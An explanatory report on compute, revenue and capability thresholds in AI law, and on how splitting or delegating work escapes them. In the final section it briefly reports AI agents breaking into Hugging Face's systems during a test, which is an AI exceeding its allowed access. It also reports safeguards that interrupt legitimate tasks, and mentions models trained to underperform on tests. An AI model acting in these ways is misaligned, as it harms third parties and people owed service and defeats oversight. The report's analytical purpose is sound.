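# Threshold-based oversight of AI systems and evasion by delegating work to other actors

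## What a regulatory threshold is, and how AI laws use one

A regulatory threshold is a stated quantity or condition that triggers a legal duty. Tax law, banking law, environmental law and merger control all depend on thresholds, because an authority that had to examine every deposit, factory and company purchase would have little time for the important ones. Since 2023 governments have also used thresholds to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and several later statutes and bills attach duties to AI models whose training took more than a stated amount of computing. Some add heavier duties for companies that earn or spend more than a stated sum.

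Any such threshold can miss work that several actors share. If a developer splits a job among subsidiaries, hires a contractor for part of it, or builds on a model that someone else trained, each participant may stay below the threshold even though the whole job is well above it. Lawmakers faced this problem long before AI, when bank customers divided their cash deposits, companies bought rivals in instalments, and governments sent contractors abroad in place of soldiers who would have counted against a limit. The commercial and military rules written in response are the main precedents for drafters of AI thresholds.

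### The parts of a threshold

American banks must report a customer's cash transactions to the Treasury when they total more than $10,000 in a business day. Like every threshold, this rule has four parts. The metric is what the threshold counts, in this case dollars in cash. The unit of account is what the metric is added up over, in this case one customer on one day. The level is $10,000, and the legal consequence is that the bank must file a report.

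People argue mostly about the level, but the unit of account often matters more. If the cash rule applied to each transaction separately, two deposits of $6,000 on the same afternoon would pass without a report. With the day as the unit, the bank has to add them together. The same holds for AI. The EU's main compute line applies to one model at a time, so a company that trains two models with 60 per cent of the stated amount each has used 120 per cent of it in total and has crossed nothing. The revenue lines in American laws work differently: they add up money across a developer and its affiliates, an affiliate being a company that controls, is controlled by, or shares control with another. (Who counts as the developer in the first place is a separate and harder problem.)

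Thresholds also differ in their legal consequences. A reporting trigger, such as the cash rule, requires someone to notify an authority but not to get its consent. An authorisation trigger requires another body's consent before an act can go ahead. For example, two large companies cannot complete a merger in the EU until the competition authority clears it, and in some countries the government cannot send troops abroad without a vote in parliament. Staying below a reporting trigger saves paperwork and keeps a matter private, but staying below an authorisation trigger is usually more valuable because nobody gets the chance to refuse.

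The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the California and New York statutes trigger reporting requirements and other duties, such as testing a model, securing it against theft or publishing a safety plan. None of these laws requires an authority's consent before a developer trains or releases a model.

### Avoidance, evasion and accident

Delegation means having another actor do work that would otherwise count towards one's own threshold. Structuring means dividing one activity into parts that each stay below the threshold. The two often go together, but a company can structure without delegating, by splitting one large project into two smaller ones that it runs itself. It can also delegate without considering the law, because a contractor is cheaper or better at the job.

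Suppose a developer reports that a model is at 90 per cent of a regulatory threshold. An official who sees only that number cannot tell why it is below the threshold. The developer may have wanted a model of that size and never looked at the statute. Its engineers may have stopped training early because its lawyers had read the statute, which is avoidance and is lawful unless another rule forbids it. Or the true figure may have been above the threshold and the developer reported a lower one, which is evasion.

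Whether it is legal to stay below a threshold can depend on a person's purpose. US federal law makes it a crime to split cash deposits to prevent a bank from reporting them, even if the money is honest and each deposit would otherwise be lawful. This is an example of an anti-avoidance clause, which disregards or forbids arrangements people make to stay below a threshold. Legislators can also cover divided work regardless of motive. An aggregation rule counts related parts together toward the threshold, and an attribution rule treats one actor's work as another's. If a statute contains none of these, a developer who plans a training run to end just below the threshold has complied with the statute.

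### How to count training compute

Most AI thresholds are based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single calculation on decimal numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication. The thresholds in these laws refer to the total number of operations, whereas chip makers quote FLOP *per second*, which measures speed.

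Ten thousand AI chips would need about 29 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and more than nine months to reach the American threshold of 10^26. This assumes that each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, and that it runs at 40 per cent of that peak.

A developer can estimate the total before training begins from two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. The estimate is:

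training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4 more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it has been the standard rule of thumb since.

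Training a model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 90 per cent of the European threshold and 9 per cent of the American one.

That is a thin margin under the European rule. At the same model size, training on 16.7 trillion tokens would reach 10^25, and so would a further round of training that added about 12 per cent to the total. Developers routinely follow the main run with fine-tuning (more training on a narrower set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Article 51 of the AI Act refers to the cumulative computation used for training, so these later rounds count towards the total.

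The formula is also only an approximation. It omits some of the computation needed to relate the tokens of a long document to one another. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the formula should count the parameters active per token, not the total. A developer can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. In the example above, the 10,000 chips would have run for about 26 days. If either estimate were 12 per cent too low, the model would exceed the threshold.

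### AI thresholds in December 2026

The 10^26 figure entered American policy through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, ending the federal reporting requirement, but state legislators kept the 10^26 figure.

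**The European Union.** The EU uses two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from guidelines that the European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, published in July of that year. Above roughly this level, a model that generates language, images or video counts as "general-purpose" and is subject to basic duties on documentation and copyright. At the time, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used that much compute and another 126 that might have, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

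The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The threshold creates only a presumption. The provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP may contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The criteria for designation, reproduced in Mishcon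 de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the data as well as compute. The developer of the model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore avoids the presumption but may still face the duties.

The drafters expected the threshold to change. Recital 111 (as published by Mishcon de Reya) calls it an initial threshold to be adjusted later, and Article 51(3) (on ai-act-law.eu) directs the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

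California's SB 53 has no presumption. Under the definitions that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier model is a foundation model (one with broad training data and a wide range of uses) trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications counts towards the total. A frontier developer is a person who has trained such a model or started to, and who has used or intends to use that much compute. A developer can therefore qualify on the first day of a training run, months before the count reaches 10^26. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

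New York's RAISE Act originally used different tests, but amendments aligned its compute and revenue thresholds with California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, April 2026). Illinois then passed SB 315 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, on the federal proposals of June 2026). Utah's HB 286 used the same 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

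The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put three tiers of duty into federal law. In the July text, the first tier again starts at 10^26 operations. The two upper tiers depend on both revenue and "AI-related development expenditures", which include training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation. Both are totaled over the preceding 36 months, include affiliates, and are recalculated on the first day of each month. To enter the large tier, a developer must exceed $50 million in revenue *and* reach $1 billion in spending. For the very large tier, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

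These tests and California's would sort companies differently. A developer above the compute line that earns $200 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI stays out of California's upper tier, but it is large under the federal bill because over three years it has earned $600 million and spent $1.2 billion. If it instead earned $600 million a year and spent $200 million, it would be large in California but not under the bill. An investor-funded laboratory that sells nothing would avoid the upper tiers of both, however much it spent. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a test that would close this gap by requiring very large models plus *either* $500 million a year in AI revenue *or* $1 billion a year in AI research spending, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

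| Law | Metric and level | Unit of account | Main consequence | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | One model | Presumption of systemic risk, open to challenge; notice to the Commission; testing, risk, incident and security duties | In application since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| California SB 53, frontier developer | Training compute above 10^26 operations | One model, with the developer's later modifications | Transparency report on release; incident reports to the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
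| California SB 53, large frontier developer | As above, plus revenue above $500 million | Developer and affiliates, preceding calendar year | Published safety framework; risk-assessment summaries to the state | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | One model; developer and affiliates | Published safety framework; incident reports to the state | Enacted; effective 1 January 2027 |
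| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models, a class that California and New York define at 10^26 operations | The developer | Duties in the same field as the California and New York statutes | Passed in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Training compute above 10^26 operations | One model, with the developer's later modifications | Transparency report on release; incident reports to the Commerce Department | Bill, in committee |
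| FRONTIER Act, large tier | As above, plus revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Developer and affiliates, 36 months | Registration; published safety framework; yearly outside audit | Bill, in committee |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | As above, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Developer and affiliates, 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation | Bill, in committee |

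The federal bill comes closer than the others to government control over a model, but like them it has no authorisation trigger, so developers would not need permission to begin. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. This power would apply from the lowest tier upwards, so the compute threshold alone determines who is subject to it.

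The bill would also have a new Under Secretary of Commerce review the thresholds at least every two years, with the power to raise them but not lower them. One factor in the review is progress in algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute, that would be a reason to lower the thresholds, but the Under Secretary could not do so.

The bill has made little progress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, and it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee that day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised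 version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

The clearest change in that summary concerns state law. The July text would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, and Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as its targets. Under the revision, state laws with stronger protections than the federal law would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), which noted on 29 November that the full text had not yet been released. Two days later, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cited a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The July figures in the table are therefore the latest available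 in legislative text, and the revision may change them. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

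## What the number counts: training compute and company spending

Legislators who want to regulate dangerous AI models have to choose something to measure before anyone knows which models are dangerous. Most have chosen training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend that choice in detail in *Training Compute Thresholds*, though they do not claim that compute measures danger well. They argue that compute rises with capability, that a developer can estimate it before training begins, that outsiders can check it, and that a developer who cuts it gets a weaker model. Compute also rises with cost, so a compute threshold mostly spares the start-ups and universities that could least afford to comply.

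### Compute and risk

More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error when it predicts text. A model with a lower loss usually does better at practical tasks, and a model that does more things well can do more harm, either because people misuse it or because many people rely on it when it fails.

The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and loss, which Kaplan and colleagues and later researchers found to follow regular "scaling laws". The links from loss to ability and from ability to risk are weaker. Heim and Koessler note that larger models have done worse than smaller ones at some tasks, and that an ability can seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well a society copes with attacks.

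Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) went further. According to the summary in Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), Hooker holds that the relationship between compute and risk is neither stable nor monotonic, meaning that more compute does not always bring more risk. Heim and Koessler concede much of this and call compute a "very crude proxy", but argue that a crude measure is good enough when the consequence is mild. If crossing the threshold means notifying a regulator and testing the model, the developer of a harmless large model loses some time and money, and the tests show whether stricter measures are necessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) also treats compute as a filter and calls for a mechanism for updating it. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds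 at your peril* makes the practical argument that, without a cheap filter, developers would have to run expensive evaluations on thousands of models that foreseeably pose no such risk.

This answers Hooker's objection for large models that turn out to be harmless, but not for dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to report or test. Delegation and structuring produce cases of the second kind. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but it has to find out about the model without a mandatory report.

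### Estimating compute and checking it

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so a law can impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft. Capability tests cannot trigger duties that early because there is no model to test yet.

According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the difficulty is deciding which computation to include. States would have to decide whether to count the computation used when one model writes training text for another, the operations lost when a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, and the computation used by a model that keeps learning after its release. A regulated model might also discover a better design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. States would then have to decide whether the new model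 inherits the old one's status. They could answer these questions differently, so that the same model falls under the law in one state and outside it in another.

Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act partly settles which compute counts. It includes pre-training (the long main run), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler argued for counting pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute. That reason has since weakened. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that training after the main run took 10 to 20 per cent of the total, and many observers expected the share to grow.

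A dispute over 15 per cent hardly matters for most models, because the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year. But it matters a great deal to a developer just below the threshold, such as the one in the previous section with a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and developers who plan around a threshold will tend to be close to it.

Outsiders can check compute more easily than most alternative measures. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can confirm the total without seeing the customer's data or designs. But no cloud company can do this for a developer that uses its own data centres, and if a developer spreads a training run over several cloud companies, each can confirm only part of the total. Some proposals would require data centres to identify only customers who rent enough computing to train a regulated model. *Decentralized Training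 and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, points out that customers could also learn from such a rule how small to make each piece of a run to avoid being identified. Training across distant sites is technically hard, and the essay leaves open how far it will develop.

Transformer replies that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. That is a fair point about evasion, but it is less reassuring about avoidance, where the company reports every figure correctly.

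### Getting the same model from less compute

Heim and Koessler consider compute hard to game. A developer can train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test was meant to measure, but training it with a tenth of the compute produces a worse model. This holds only if the design and training method stay the same, and both keep improving.

Hyperdimensional put OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters and noted that 18 months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks. Parameter count is not the same as training compute, and a small model can match a large one on a few benchmarks without matching it elsewhere. Still, a threshold meant for models like GPT-4 would eventually miss some models with similar abilities. Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and other ways of reusing models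 also save compute.

Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as ordinary progress, not circumvention. That is true of the developer's motives, but either way, a regulator looking for dangerous abilities no longer detects the model. They also consider effective compute, a metric that would correct for better algorithms by expressing a model's performance as the amount of compute older methods would have needed to reach it. Researchers have not agreed on which performance to measure or when, and developers can measure it only after training. Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use the metric for now.

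### Computation spent when people use a model

A larger gap opened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did better at many tasks when it used more computation for inference, the process of running a trained model to produce an answer. A company can also have a model produce many answers and keep the best. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the small versions, o1-mini and o3-mini, were unlikely to have crossed 10^26 operations, although o3-mini matched the full o1 in mathematics and coding within months.

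When developers gained most from pre-training, regulators could find the leading companies by tracking chips and energy, and could roughly predict what a training run would produce, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). These methods work less well when the gains come from inference. Compute used for inference does not count towards the EU threshold, and it did not count under Executive Order 14110 either.

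Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that, for most abilities, a developer who uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can use about 100 times less training compute, after which the gains usually level off. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the usual inference compute can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. One likely reason is that a program can often check mathematical answers and code, which makes it easy to find one good attempt among thousands. Some cyberattacks may also be easy to check this way.

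These figures are rough. They are based on a 2023 study by Epoch AI, which predates o1, and the underlying experiments were not designed to measure the exchange.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 operations for inference, roughly what a model of that size needs to produce one token. With a thousand times as much inference compute, or 10^14 operations, it should perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26, though its training compute is still only a tenth of the European threshold. (Their example raises inference to 10^15 operations and calls this a thousandfold increase, but it is ten thousandfold.)

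Pistillo and Villalobos suspect that cost will deter developers from trading training compute for inference compute, since they pay for training once but for extra inference with every answer. Whether it does depends on how many answers they need. For a 1,000-token answer, the thousandfold increase raises the compute used from 10^14 to 10^17 operations. The saving in training was nearly 10^26 operations, so about a billion answers would use it up. A public chatbot giving 100 million answers a day would reach that total in ten days. A company that wanted its model to work on a few thousand hard problems would never come close, and outsiders are least likely to notice this kind of use.

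Pistillo and Villalobos recommend converting extra inference into the training compute it replaces and adding that to the model's total. The example above would then count as 10^26. One problem is that regulators would have to monitor how people use hundreds of models, because that many were trained with more than 10^23 operations. The developer also may not control the total. If it sells or gives away the model, a different company, which has trained nothing, decides how long to run it.

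Ansari catalogues twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference in a September 2026 preprint. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses the basic technology commercially, though this doesn't show how well they would work as regulation. Ansari says the ratings hold only where the company running the model cooperates and its users have modest skills, and that none of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state. The ratings come from one author, and a second rater who checked seven of the twenty agreed exactly on five. Monitoring individual queries also intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting chips in a training run. Inference therefore remains the clearest gap in a training-compute threshold, and nobody has shown a workable way to count it.

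### How a fixed threshold ages

A threshold written as a fixed number of operations covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models such thresholds will cover. When they wrote, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were estimated to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and two to exceed 10^26. In their central projection, the computing power available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40 per cent of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

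| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP, running total | Models above 10^26 FLOP, running total | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The table gives the median forecast, with the 90 per cent range in brackets. The last column covers a single year's releases and the others are running totals, which exaggerates the contrast. But the medians imply that yearly additions also grow, from 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 to 48 in 2028.

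The ranges deserve more attention than the medians. Kumar and Manning worked from a database of notable models, which probably leaves some out. They checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts fell within its ranges, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens the check. The counts also include models that the EU won't regulate, since some developers will never offer theirs there. And if companies move computing from training to inference faster than the forecast assumes, fewer models will cross the threshold, even though they will be no less capable.

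Hyperdimensional describes a dilemma for regulators deciding whether to raise the threshold as compute and spending grow. A fixed threshold will come to cover start-ups and other small developers as prices fall, but a rising one will miss small models that match the large models of a year or two earlier.

Heim and Koessler distinguish the effects of better algorithms from those of cheaper chips, which people often conflate. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper chips let more companies afford 10^25 operations without changing what that many operations can produce. This is a reason to raise the threshold if the regulator is short of staff, though doing so means accepting more risk. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency together, which Heim and Koessler suspect reflects a misunderstanding. Tests showing that models just above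 the existing threshold are harmless could also justify raising it.

In its final form, California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Heim and Koessler estimated, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. They also cite a finding that operations per dollar on AI chips double every 2.1 years, so the same sum would buy about 2.8 × 10^26 two years later. The dollar condition would therefore have raised the effective threshold as chips improved, without a new decision by a regulator, but it would not have adjusted for better algorithms.

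Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations and the rule covered everything within a factor of ten, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. The advantage, shown in the last column of the table, is that a regulator could plan for around 15 new models a year. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as already leaning toward this approach because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, although the 10^25 figure changes only when the Commission amends it.

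A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants early warning of new dangers, which are likely to appear first in the largest models. It works much less well for known dangers. If a model trained with 10^26 operations can help someone build a biological weapon, the rule would stop covering it once a competitor trained a model a hundred times larger, even though the smaller model would be no safer. Developers would also need to know the size of a rival's largest training run, which the rival may want to keep secret.

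### Counting a company's money

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a frontier AI law should apply to a company, rather than a model, once the company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing, passes a stated amount. The duties would then cover all of the company's work. Powerful AI products now combine several models with other software, so the size of any one model is less informative than it was. Some dangers also lie outside the model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a thief taking the secret of a new training method. A spending trigger would also keep a large developer subject to the law when its engineers change techniques. American regulators already supervise banks and insurers at the company level, partly because these companies' products change so quickly.

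The proposal assumes that the most dangerous systems come from rich companies. When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, five to ten American companies were building frontier systems that each cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But the efficiency gains that undermine a compute threshold also make a powerful model cheaper to build. On Heim and Koessler's estimate, a company with $300 million could pay for the computing in four training runs of 10^26 operations, though salaries and failed experiments would reduce the number. A spending trigger of $1 billion would not cover that company.

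Current laws and bills combine the two measures, using financial tests to decide which duties apply to companies already past the compute threshold. California's law and the FRONTIER Act keep some duties for companies below the financial cutoff. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would instead include a revenue test in its definition of a frontier developer, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. Under that draft, a company with too little revenue would not be a frontier developer, however large its model.

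Anthropic (2026) also proposed exempting small companies. Its June 2026 framework would cover only developers that pass both the money test described earlier ($500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending) and a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in American statutes. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of that size cost about $7 million, so nearly any company that passes the money test could afford one. In practice, the money test would therefore mostly determine which developers are covered.

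Anthropic's July 2025 proposal set the thresholds at $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in research and capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The newer version exempts companies earning between $100 million and $500 million unless they spend heavily on research. It also no longer mentions capital spending, which could matter for a company that buys its chips instead of renting them. Anthropic has an interest in where the thresholds are set, because the rule would cover Anthropic and exempt smaller rivals. But it also recommends that an agency review the criteria every year, and accepts that a capability threshold may become necessary as dangerous models take less compute to train.

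### When the work moves to another company

Suppose a company earns $800 million a year from an AI service and decides to stop training its own models. It pays three unrelated laboratories $400 million each to develop a specialised model, and combines the three models into one product. Each laboratory uses 6 × 10^25 operations. The laboratories have no other customers, and each spends less than $1 billion a year on research.

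The product now depends on 1.8 × 10^26 operations of training, but no single model has reached 10^26. California therefore has no frontier developer to regulate, and the buyer's $800 million is irrelevant because the revenue test applies only to companies that pass the compute test. A threshold set relative to the largest run would have the same weakness, since it also applies to one model at a time. The EU threshold is low enough to cover each of the three models, but models trained with 9 × 10^24 operations each would escape the presumption there too.

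Under Anthropic's proposal, each laboratory meets the compute threshold but not the financial one. The buyer meets the financial threshold but has not trained a model. The rule therefore covers none of the four companies unless a regulator treats commissioning a model as developing one.

The spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour works better here. A $1 billion limit would cover the buyer, which has spent $1.2 billion, if the statute counts payments to contractors as research spending. However many laboratories the buyer uses, all the payments end up in one set of accounts. Revenue is also hard to disguise by outsourcing, but it shows who sold the product, not who built it.

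The buyer could still get round a spending rule by changing what it buys or how it pays. A subscription to a finished model may not count as research and development, and a payment in shares or in time on the buyer's own chips may not either. If the buyer then runs the models a thousand times longer than usual, it may record the electricity and chip rental as an ordinary cost of serving customers.

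Much of the weakness in the example comes from requiring a company to meet both thresholds. A law that applied to anyone who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model *or* spent more than $1 billion a year would cover the buyer and a small company with one very large model. It would also cover some companies that turned out to be harmless. It would still miss a small company that reached a dangerous capability with little compute and money. A regulator could find that company only by testing what its model can do.

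## Capability thresholds, and systems made of several models

A capability threshold is a level of measured or judged ability at which extra safeguards or duties apply. It comes closer than compute or money to what worries regulators, but ability has no natural unit. Someone, usually the company that built the model, has to choose the tests, decide which tools the model may use in them, and judge whether the results amount to the ability the threshold describes.

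### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the rules it applies to its own most capable models, in December 2023. The framework sets a High and a Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves AI. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

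On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a program that takes actions with tools. OpenAI therefore applied some of the consequences of the Critical level on the basis of doubt alone, more than three weeks before it formally placed Astra at that level on 1 September.

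OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says that Astra scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that some of these flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from flaws disclosed later. Astra's success rate on those was 31.5 per cent, against 5.5 per cent for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family.

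OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a browser and the core of an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra had web access, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents, which take on parts of the main agent's work. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the commercial version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the commercial version. In the operating system test, it took control within 12 hours.

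Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Different targets, time limits or tools could explain the difference from the in-house result. The difference matters because both conditions for Critical refer to hardened systems, and the definition doesn't include a standard for "hardened" or a number for "many".

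OpenAI was unsure which level applied and chose the stricter one, though this was somewhat to its disadvantage. Nobody outside the company had to be convinced. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decided they were sufficient for release.

According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the framework requires safeguards during development as well as at release, and calls for further development to stop until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. It began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after the designation.

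The main lasting effect was on access. With its normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of test requests for a demonstration exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw), compared with 92 per cent for vetted defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The safeguards can also inconvenience ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that they might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

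In October OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, Critical. Terra costs half as much to use as its predecessor, and OpenAI says it matches Astra on one benchmark of professional work at a tenth of the price per token. A low price doesn't show that a model was trained with little compute, but the case shows the advantage of testing ability directly. OpenAI gave Terra the same protections as Astra because of what it could do, and a low development budget would not have exempted it.

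### Who sets the level

A company that sets its own threshold can also move it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical level. In the breach, which happened in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, which gives a developer a reason to define the next level leniently, though the revision may well make the rules stricter.

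American legislation mostly lets developers set the capability threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require each large frontier developer to identify the risk thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer would then have to test every frontier model against those thresholds and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through means such as weapons assistance or an unsupervised cyberattack. But it does not define how capable a model must be to pose that risk.

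Two developers could therefore obey the same law with different thresholds, and identical models could be above one company's threshold and below the other's. The yearly audit would not correct this, because the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. Only the very large developers would face a reviewer who judges whether the framework is adequate. In the EU, the Commission can itself decide that a model has high-impact capabilities. However, Ansari cites Carey's criticism that the AI Act still leaves much of the work of defining risk to private companies.

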